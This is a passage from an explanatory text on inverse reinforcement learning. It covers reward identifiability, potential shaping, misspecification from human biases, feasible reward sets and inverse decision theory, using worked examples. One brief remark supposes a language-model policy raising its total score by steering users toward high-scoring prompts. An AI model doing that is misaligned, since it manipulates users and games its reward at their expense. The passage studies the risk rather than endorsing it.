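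An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has walked past it many times. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on 1% of trips past it, and someone who does care never would. If Alice is equally likely beforehand to be either kind of person and the vase has survived 300 trips, the probability that she cares about it is about 95%. After only three trips, it is about 51%. Shah and Krasheninnikov demonstrate this limitation with a vase in a part of the room that Alice seldom visits, where the robot learns almost nothing from its survival.

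The inferred reward can also conflict with what Alice asks for. A messy room suggests that she doesn't mind mess, even if she has just told the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the reward for her request, using an adjustable weight, but they say asking Alice would be better.

These first experiments used small grids in which the robot knew the result of every action. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robots by training networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that could have produced it. Given a few states that a skilled policy had reached, the system learned to perform the task fairly well. According to the paper, however, the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about the reward. A room, for example, contains evidence only about things its occupants had the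 chance and ability to change.

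## How much of a person's goal can the data settle?

The more walks the phone logs, the more precisely we can estimate how much the walker dislikes mud. But some questions about a goal would stay open even with unlimited data, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would fix the reward function. To look at this problem alone, suppose that the model of how the person chooses is exactly right. (Real people depart from every such model, which causes further errors.)

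Suppose the walker never makes a mistake and always takes route A, which is dry and takes 10 minutes. She never takes the dry 14-minute route, so she must prefer shorter walks. She never takes the muddy 6-minute route either, so avoiding mud must matter more to her than saving four minutes. But it could matter as much as saving five minutes or five hundred, and more walks along route A wouldn't narrow that down. The estimate from her actual log, in which she sometimes took the other routes, was 5.5 minutes. Under the Boltzmann model, how often she departs from her favourite route shows how strong her preferences are.

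### Changes that leave behaviour the same

We can describe what the data can't settle by listing the changes to a reward function that don't affect the behaviour it predicts.

*Rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change how a perfect chooser would act. With a Boltzmann chooser, we can detect rescaling only if we know $\beta$, because a change in $\beta$ can cancel it.

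*Potential shaping* gives every situation an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. It adds the potential when the person arrives and subtracts it when they leave:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path, these additions and subtractions cancel, except at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

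Every path from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best choices stay the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all the potentials are equal.

*Redistribution* changes how an action's reward depends on its outcome, but keeps the action's average reward the same. For example, if a coin flip decides between two outcomes, adding 3 to the reward for heads and subtracting 3 from the reward for tails leaves the average unchanged. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

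If the person always takes a best action, we can also change the reward in any way that keeps the same actions best. Choose any new set of values $\psi(s)$ for the situations. Then set the rewards so that

$$r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s') \;\le\; \psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were already best and strict inequality for the rest. The data give no indication of how much worse the other actions are. In places that the person never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make a visit worthwhile.

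### What each kind of data leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which changes to a reward function don't affect demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding results for comparisons. The table combines these results, excluding unreachable situations and impossible outcomes.

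| Unlimited data | Scale | Potential shaping | Also open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect chooser | Open | Open | Any other change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy chooser | Fixed | Open | Redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | Open | Partly open | Possibly more |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles between whole runs | Open | Partly open | Nothing |
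| Boltzmann comparisons of whole runs | Fixed | Partly open | Nothing |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | Fixed | Fixed | Nothing |

"Fixed" means fixed when $\beta$ is known. "Partly open" means that the potential must be the same at every starting point, because comparing runs from different starting points would reveal any difference.

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. When judgments are split, the size of the split shows how much better one answer is than the other, whereas a unanimous verdict shows only which is better. The order alone isn't enough when outcomes involve chance. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we still don't know whether they would rather have B for certain or a coin flip between A and C, but we can find out by asking them to compare gambles. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily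 on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times.

The last row of the table is also more optimistic than practice warrants, because it allows comparisons of any two clips, even a single step against an empty clip. If every clip has the same length, adding a constant to the reward for each step raises both totals equally, so comparisons can't reveal the constant.

For demonstrations by a noisy chooser, we can count what is missing. Suppose that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy that sometimes takes every action, and any function $v(s)$ whatsoever, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has $v$ as its values. With $\beta = 1$, it is

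$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

In a world with 100 situations and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 100 undetermined, one per situation. The person's choices show how much better one action is than another overall, but not how much of the benefit comes immediately and how much later.

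### Why the ambiguity matters

Suppose a person can press "left" to reach place X or "right" to reach place Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 0, leaving Y gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. Suppose we then add 5 to the reward for pressing "left" and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving X. Somebody later reroutes "left" to a third place, Z, which gives no reward.

| Path | True reward | Altered reward |
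|---|---|---|
| Left, through X | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Right, through Y | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left after rerouting, through Z | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Before the rerouting, both rewards give the same totals, so no amount of observation could distinguish them. Afterward, a system with the altered reward prefers "left" by 5 to 1, although the person would still go right.

The alteration is potential shaping with a potential of 5 at X and 0 elsewhere, but shaping alone didn't cause the failure. If the extra 5 had been a reward for arriving at X, it would have disappeared when "left" stopped leading there. But "left" had always led to X, so the data couldn't show whether the extra 5 was for taking the action or for reaching the place. Potential shaping defined over places stays harmless when the routes change.

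Skalse and Abate prove that the data can't guarantee that a small change in the environment will do only a small amount of damage. Suppose "left" leads to X 99% of the time and to Z 1% of the time. Lowering the reward for landing in X by 5 and raising the reward for landing in Z by 495 leaves the average unchanged, since 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 495 = 0. But if the chance of landing in Z rises from 1% to 2%, "left" gains 5 points on average, and larger changes to the two rewards could make this gain as large as we like. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they rank all policies in opposite orders. They show that if the transition probabilities change in even one situation, rewards that fit the old data equally well can be as far apart as the scale allows.

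The same is true of the discount factor. A bonus of 9 for arriving at X and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly when $\gamma = 0.9$, but they add up to a gain of 1 for a system with $\gamma = 0.8$.

These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours small, simple rewards would be unlikely to pick one that gives 495 for landing in Z, although the data don't rule it out.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

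Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter if the system acts in the environment where it learned, with the same discount factor. When the person chooses according to a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model, every reward that fits unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Before the rerouting, for example, a system with the altered reward would correctly go right.

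Demonstrations by a perfect chooser give a weaker guarantee. All the rewards that fit have the same best policies, but they can rank the other policies differently. If the walker always takes route A, we can't predict whether she would choose the muddy route or the 14-minute one on a day when A is closed. That depends on whether she would walk an extra eight minutes to avoid mud, and we know only that she would walk an extra four. The ranking of the other policies matters in practice because reinforcement learning often finds a good policy rather than the best one. Even the weaker guarantee requires that the person sometimes takes every action tied for best. Without that condition, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

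For language models, the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores is harmless as long as the policy only chooses between answers to a given prompt. It could matter if the system added up scores over several turns of a conversation, because each answer influences what the user asks next. The policy could then raise its total score by steering the user towards prompts that happen to have high zero points.

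### Watching the person in several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the same person after something changes. If "left" now leads to Z and the person still presses "right", the altered reward is wrong.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments are often enough to identify the whole reward function, up to an added constant. Their argument uses the earlier formula twice. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions for it must be equal:

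$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

We know everything here except $v_1$ and $v_2$. With 100 situations and 4 actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. If $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, and $|S|$ is the number of situations, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

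$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The missing 1 is the constant, which no behaviour can reveal.

The environments don't have to differ much. On a grid of 100 squares, the test succeeded when moves went astray at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. It also succeeded when only the discount factor differed. But according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the test can fail for two different environments if shaping the reward with one potential in the first produces the same altered reward as shaping it with another potential in the second.

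A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. At the last step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, because nothing comes later. Someone who had time to press a button but not to leave X or Y afterward would be indifferent between the buttons under the true reward, but would prefer "left" under the altered one. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices as a known deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the person's actions can lead to enough different sequences of situations.

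Some parts of a reward stay hidden in every environment. Suppose the walker's reward includes a bonus for sunny days. She can't influence the weather, so the bonus affects all her options equally, and we can't tell from her choices whether she likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the situation includes a variable that evolves by itself, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward.

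This gap is harmless as long as no one can control the variable, and a reward can transfer to new conditions without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent around. After they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing more experts didn't narrow down the reward further. The recovered reward was still wrong, yet it produced the best policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced, though this wouldn't be assured for a system that could control the wind.

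These results assume that the goal stays the same while the environment changes. Data from two people in different environments works only if they want the same things, so observing one person in changing surroundings is safer. The method also needs accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make the rank test pass when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this. Finally, the reward must depend only on the situation and the action. If it can depend on where the action leads, some redistribution of reward usually remains possible.

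### Combining feedback and restricting the reward

Another option is to combine kinds of data that leave different questions open. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave strictly less open than either alone if each rules out something the other can't. However, they find that most sources have similar gaps when the environment stays the same. In the rerouting example, adding comparisons of whole runs to demonstrations doesn't help, since both rewards give the same totals. Comparing a clip of someone pressing "left" with a clip of someone pressing "right" would separate the two rewards, as long as the judge considers only what happens in the clip. A judge who thinks about where each button leads would be comparing whole runs again.

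Engineers can also narrow the possibilities by assumption, for example by assuming that only places matter and that actions are neither good nor bad in themselves. Then nobody can add 5 to "left", and the problem disappears. But this assumption is wrong for a person who minds pressing the button.

Rolland and colleagues show how powerful such assumptions can be, using an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so the reward can't be identified in general. But when they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and the amount invested, data from two environments identified all three weights exactly. If a real manager also wanted to run a large company for its own sake, the method would have no separate weight for that motive, and the weights on sales or capital could be wrong as a result.

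A Bayesian prior is a softer version of the same remedy. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour explain every observation equally well, so Bayes's rule never changes their relative odds, even though priors usually matter less as evidence accumulates. If the prior makes one reward ten times as probable as the other, it will still be ten times as probable after a million demonstrations.

### Keeping every reward that fits

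A system can keep the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function compatible with the data, instead of choosing one reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build this set in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume only that each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount, not that people follow the Boltzmann rule. Each demonstrator then gives a set of linear constraints, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

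We can do this by hand for the walker. Measure everything in minutes, and let $m$ be the cost of walking through mud. Her average cost is $9.2 + 0.3m$, and the best she could do is the smaller of 10 (route A) and $6 + m$ (route B). If we assume that she loses at most one minute per walk on average, then

$$9.2 + 0.3m - \min(10,\; 6 + m) \le 1$$

which holds when $m$ is between about 3.1 and 6. Suppose her husband has the same tastes, always takes route A, and loses at most 0.2 minutes. His walks require $m$ to be at least 3.8, so the two of them together leave a range of 3.8 to 6. The Boltzmann estimate of 5.5 is inside it.

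Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues also prove that with enough varied demonstrators, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would give, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly perfect. But the set depends on the stated limits. If we had assumed that the walker loses at most half a minute, the range would have been 3.9 to 4.3, which excludes the Boltzmann estimate. With a limit below 0.4 minutes, no value of $m$ would fit.

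The feasible set also contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, and a program that picks an arbitrary member of the set may return one of them. (The walker's calculation avoided this by assuming each minute lowers her reward.) To choose a single reward, the program still needs a tie-breaker like Ng and Russell's.

However, a system doesn't always have to choose between the rewards that fit the data. In the rerouting example, going right is worth 1 under both the true reward and the altered one. Pressing "left" after the rerouting is worth 0 under the true reward and 5 under the altered one, and other bonuses that fit the old data equally well would make it worth −5 or 500. A cautious system that kept all of these possibilities could go right, or ask the person about Z before going there.

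## What if people do not act on what they want?

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to stop would give an IRL algorithm thousands of demonstrations of smoking. Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, which average out over a long record. This person repeats the same mistake, so a longer record increases the algorithm's confidence that they want to smoke. The example comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who point out that a model can predict such a person well and still fail to identify what they value.

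*Misspecification* is a mismatch between how people choose and how a learning method assumes they choose. The film example below comes from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), and the other examples come from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019).

| Source of error | What the person does | What a standard method may infer |
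|---|---|---|
| False belief | Starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep and misses the deadline | They enjoy writing at night |
| Impatience | Prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes | They choose at random |
| Limited planning | Takes a small reward nearby without ever considering a larger one further off | They prefer the small one |
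| Inexperience | Tries every genre of film before settling on thrillers | They like variety |

Even a modest false belief can distort an estimate. The walker's log implied that avoiding mud was worth 5.5 minutes to her, on the assumption that she knows the muddy route takes 6 minutes. Suppose she believes it takes 8. The same log then gives

$$\ln(0.30/0.60) = (8-10)(-0.448) + w_{\text{mud}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; w_{\text{mud}} = -1.589$$

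which is worth only 3.5 minutes. If she knew the true time, the muddy route would cost her 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 minutes, and she would prefer it to the dry 10-minute route. An assistant that trusted the estimate of 5.5 would keep sending her the wrong way, and more walks wouldn't correct it.

### A café and two donut shops

Evans and colleagues build such errors into their model of the person. In their main example, a diner chooses between a vegetarian café and two identical donut shops. She is impatient in a way called *hyperbolic discounting*, where a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. Unlike discounting with a fixed $\gamma$, this can reverse her preferences as a reward gets close.

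Suppose $k = 1$, a donut is worth 10, and a café meal is worth 18. The direct path to the café passes the second donut shop, and a longer path avoids it.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 7 | 1.25 | – |
| Second donut shop | 8 | 1.11 | 5.0 |
| Café, direct | 10 | 1.64 | 4.5 |
| Café, detour | 12 | 1.38 | – |

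A *naive* diner expects to go on ranking the options as she does now. She sets out for the café, reaches the second donut shop, and gives in. A *sophisticated* diner foresees this and takes the detour, which she still prefers to the nearer donut shop. Both follow the Boltzmann rule, with expected utility

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

The naive and sophisticated diners differ only in how they predict their next action $a'$. The naive diner predicts it as if the delay will be $d+1$, and the sophisticated diner as if it will be 0, the delay at which she will really choose.

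We can infer the value $x$ that the naive diner puts on the café from her path. She set out for it instead of the nearer donut shop, so $x/11 > 10/8$. She gave in one step from the second shop, so $x/4 < 10/2$. Therefore $x$ is between 13.75 and 20. Although she ate a donut, she values the café more. A model without impatience has to treat her path as noise, because a diner who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. If she takes the detour instead, $x$ is between 16.25 and 20, since above 20 she could have walked past the donuts without giving in.

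The full model uses Bayes's rule to infer the diner's impatience $k$ together with her utilities, beliefs, noise and type, so it also allows for other explanations of her route. If the detour passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner go to the café twice rated explanations of her next trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest when she ended up with a donut, and avoiding temptation highest when she took the detour. In another experiment, 71 people who knew nothing about her wrote their own explanations. The model's top three kinds of explanation for each path matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

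In the last experiment, the diner ate donuts in two episodes and took the detour to the café in a third. The model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. The participants' figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Still, the result suggests that people don't just count visits. Because the diner was fictional, the experiments could test only whether the model's inferences match people's, and people might be wrong about real diners.

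### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors a person might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot work out both the errors and the goal from any amount of behaviour.

They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy. Suppose we know exactly what the naive diner would do in every possible situation. All these pairs fit her perfectly:

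| Planner | Reward function | What eating the donut was |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient and naive | 18 for the café, 10 for a donut | A lapse |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she wanted |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | The worst thing she could do |
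| No goal: produces her policy whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Neither good nor bad to her |

A planner that produces a person's actions regardless of the reward function can be paired with any reward function and still fit her behaviour, so her behaviour rules out no reward function. Watching her in a second environment often resolves the ambiguity when the model of choice is correct, but it doesn't help here because these pairs make the same predictions in every environment. A system trying to serve her can't guarantee a small loss either, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

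When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the diner's policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The rational, anti-rational and goalless pairs consist of the policy plus a line or two of code, so they are nearly as simple as possible.
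3. A realistic pair also has to specify how much of each choice comes from bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair would need to include how much of each price is a mistake. It is therefore probably longer.

The first two steps are proven for any programming language in which simple operations take little code. The last is a conjecture that seems open to challenge, because people do have goals and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by way of them. Even then, a preference for simplicity wouldn't be enough to identify those goals. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function takes almost no code, so a diner who hates the café and plans to get what she hates is about as simple as the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that accounting for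 the program's running time doesn't help.

### Assumptions and other evidence about the person

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people can't have learned to do this from observation alone. They must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an algorithm needs such assumptions too. Assuming that people usually do fairly well at what they attempt is enough to rule out the anti-rational diner, and standard IRL already makes a stronger version of this assumption.

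Inference is still possible, but somebody has to choose the assumptions, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another study used the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

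Knowing how a person decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand. Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by losing to him, and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, we would be assuming that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents it. Finding an equivalent variable in a human brain would be much harder.

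The smoker's statement that they want to quit is also evidence. A system that treats the statement as true assumes that the person's words are more reliable than their actions on this subject.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans, with some help. In one version of their method, the network is trained on tasks where the person's goal is known, then used to infer their goals in other tasks. Another version works without any known goals, starting with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusting it to fit the person. Both versions assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

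Shah and colleagues simulated people with 12 programs that moved around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The programs included optimal, impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, each with and without random errors. To score a method, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal plan for the reward it had inferred and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

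| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. It helped most with demonstrators who were both impatient and noisy. With these demonstrators, the version with known goals scored over 98%, compared with 74–77% for an assumed Boltzmann planner.

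The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without help, the network found nearly worthless rewards. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the grid's walls, this network predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method did. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the version with known goals. Accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, are therefore not good evidence that a method has found the right goal.

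Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic about learning demonstrators' biases, because the neural networks planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the version with known goals. The exact planner also did better for every biased demonstrator that made no random errors, although it ignored their biases. But it earned less than 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, and its overall average was only 71.9%. The comparison therefore favours exact planning less than the headline result suggests, and it is weak evidence about real people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

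SC-AIRL, the 2026 model that predicted how people cross roads and overtake, learns one kind of limitation from human data, namely how far ahead people plan. Kim and colleagues, who developed it, cite evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure, and that the prospect of a large loss can stop them from thinking a path through. The model's planners add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the crossing task, and over the next 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the highway task.

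SC-AIRL predicted actions better than standard AIRL, but this doesn't show that it inferred people's goals more accurately. Kim and colleagues gave all the planners equal weight while the model learned the reward, and fitted the network that varies the planning depth only afterwards. Varying the depth could therefore improve the predictions, but it had no effect on the inferred reward.

### How much error each model tolerates

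No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much error we can tolerate in one. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise test. Let $f$ be the rule that the algorithm assumes people follow to get from a reward function to behaviour, and let $g$ be the rule they really follow. Provided that $f$ works when it is correct, the algorithm will still find a reward with the right best policies exactly when

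$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some transformation $t$ that never changes which policies are best.

If $f$ assumes perfect choice, changing the reward without changing the best policies leaves the predicted behaviour the same. So $g$ has to equal $f$, and the model tolerates no error. If $f$ is the Boltzmann rule, $t$ can change how much worse the inferior actions are, and therefore how often a person takes them. People can then make errors in any pattern, as long as the best action is always the most likely one and every action has a nonzero probability. For example, the value of $\beta$ can be wrong without causing harm. Maximum causal entropy tolerates more error than perfect choice but less than the Boltzmann rule.

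The Boltzmann model tolerates accidental slips but not errors caused by temptation. When the naive diner is one step from the second donut shop, she will most likely go in, even though she values the café more.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Suppose a person with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives up one point now for a reward 50 steps away. The reward must be worth at least $1/0.99^{50}$, or about 1.7 points. An algorithm that assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ will infer that it is worth at least 13.

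In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, because a right-or-wrong test can't distinguish small errors from large ones. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. For example, if someone chooses tea over coffee 50.5% of the time, the Boltzmann model infers that they prefer tea. If a small unmodelled habit lowers that figure to 49.5%, the model infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error on this measure. The mistake is harmless if the person hardly cares which they drink, but they might care a great deal and be very distracted, which would produce the same choices.

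Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues ran experiments with many models of bias from psychology and found large errors, which shrank as the assumed model of human behavior became more accurate.

### Limiting the errors without describing them

Finding the feasible reward set requires only a limit on how much a person loses through errors. For the walker, a limit of one minute per walk gave a range of 3.1 to 6 for the extra minutes she would accept to avoid mud. If she wrongly believes that the muddy route takes 8 minutes, her true figure is 3.5. The range includes this figure without using any information about her false belief, while the Boltzmann estimate of 5.5 is 2 minutes too high.

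But the range is only reliable if the assumed limits on people's losses are correct. The earlier calculation assumed that her husband, who always takes the dry route, loses at most 0.2 minutes per walk. If he shares her tastes and her false belief, he loses nearly half a minute. Adding his walks with the 0.2-minute limit would then raise the bottom of the range to 3.8 and exclude the true value.

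In their work on these sets, Kim and colleagues also prove that two other ways of learning from several imperfect people can fail: maximum-entropy IRL with a separate $\beta$ for each person, and fitting a reward function to a ranking of the demonstrators. Each can retain an error of a fixed size even when the error of the feasible set is arbitrarily close to zero. This is partly because looking for the most probable reward tends to give high scores to whatever people do often, whether or not it is good for them.

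### People who are still learning

Unlike the other errors, inexperience wears off. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who watches a person choose repeatedly while the person is still learning what they like. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

The paper first considers a *no-regret* learner, a person who may choose badly at the start but whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, falls to zero. The observer can do almost as well by predicting that the person's last choice is best. The observer then repeats the person's mistakes one step late, so if each choice is worth at most one point, the observer's total loss is at most one point more than the person's. If the person loses 100 points over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

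No observer can count on learning more than that. Once a viewer has settled on thrillers, their choices don't reveal whether they would rather watch a comedy or a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every inference method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices.

The other kind of learner also discovers the true rewards over time, but keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule with a fixed $\beta$. This viewer still watches a comedy now and then, and how often they do so shows how much they like comedies. An observer who knows $\beta$ can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, from the average frequency of each choice.

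| | Finding the best option | Matching Boltzmann choice probabilities | Estimating every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Guaranteed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed |

The Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to estimate every reward. For a single repeated choice, accurate estimates also identify a nearly best option. The claims about finding the best option are still conjectures because they propose particular limits on how fast the total error can grow.

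These results assume that the person's tastes stay the same while they learn. A viewer who comes to like thrillers by watching them doesn't fit either model.

### Why hard decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a simpler problem, *inverse decision theory*, in which a person makes separate yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs $c$, and failing to treat someone who is costs $1-c$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. If the evidence gives a probability $q$ of a heart attack, treatment has the lower expected cost, or an equal one, when

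$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \ge c$$

The probability at which the doctor starts to treat patients therefore shows how they weigh the two mistakes. A doctor who treats patients when the chance of a heart attack is 20% or higher considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, all doctors would act alike, and we could not infer $c$ from their choices.

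Decisions about patients near the threshold $c$ are the most useful for estimating it. To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, an observer needs a number of decisions proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ is the density of patients' probabilities around $c$. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the observer needs ten times as many decisions.

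Laidlaw and Russell show that this can work even for a doctor who makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor ignores some of the test results but makes the best possible use of the rest. An observer who knows which results the doctor ignores can still recover $c$. An observer who doesn't know can also recover it if an additional mathematical condition holds.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which rules out an anti-rational doctor. They also assume that the doctor and the observer assign the same probabilities to the same evidence. If the doctor reads a 20% risk as 30% and starts treating at that point, the observer will infer that $c$ is 0.2 when it is really 0.3.

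A known bias can help reveal what a person wants, just as a hard decision can. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a larger and a smaller reward nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows the person is an optimist can then tell which reward is larger, but one who assumes the person is rational has no good explanation for why they are walking towards a hole.

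## Can a system infer how much people care about others?

In the coin example, the person was either selfish or valued a coin for the stranger half as much as a coin for themselves. Real concern for others takes more forms than these two, and people can also be generous for selfish reasons. To infer how much someone cares, a system needs a formula for caring and a way to rule out other explanations of kind behaviour.

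### Three formulas for caring

The simplest formula is the one from the coin example. If the person gets $x$ and the other person gets $y$, then

$$U = x + \lambda y$$

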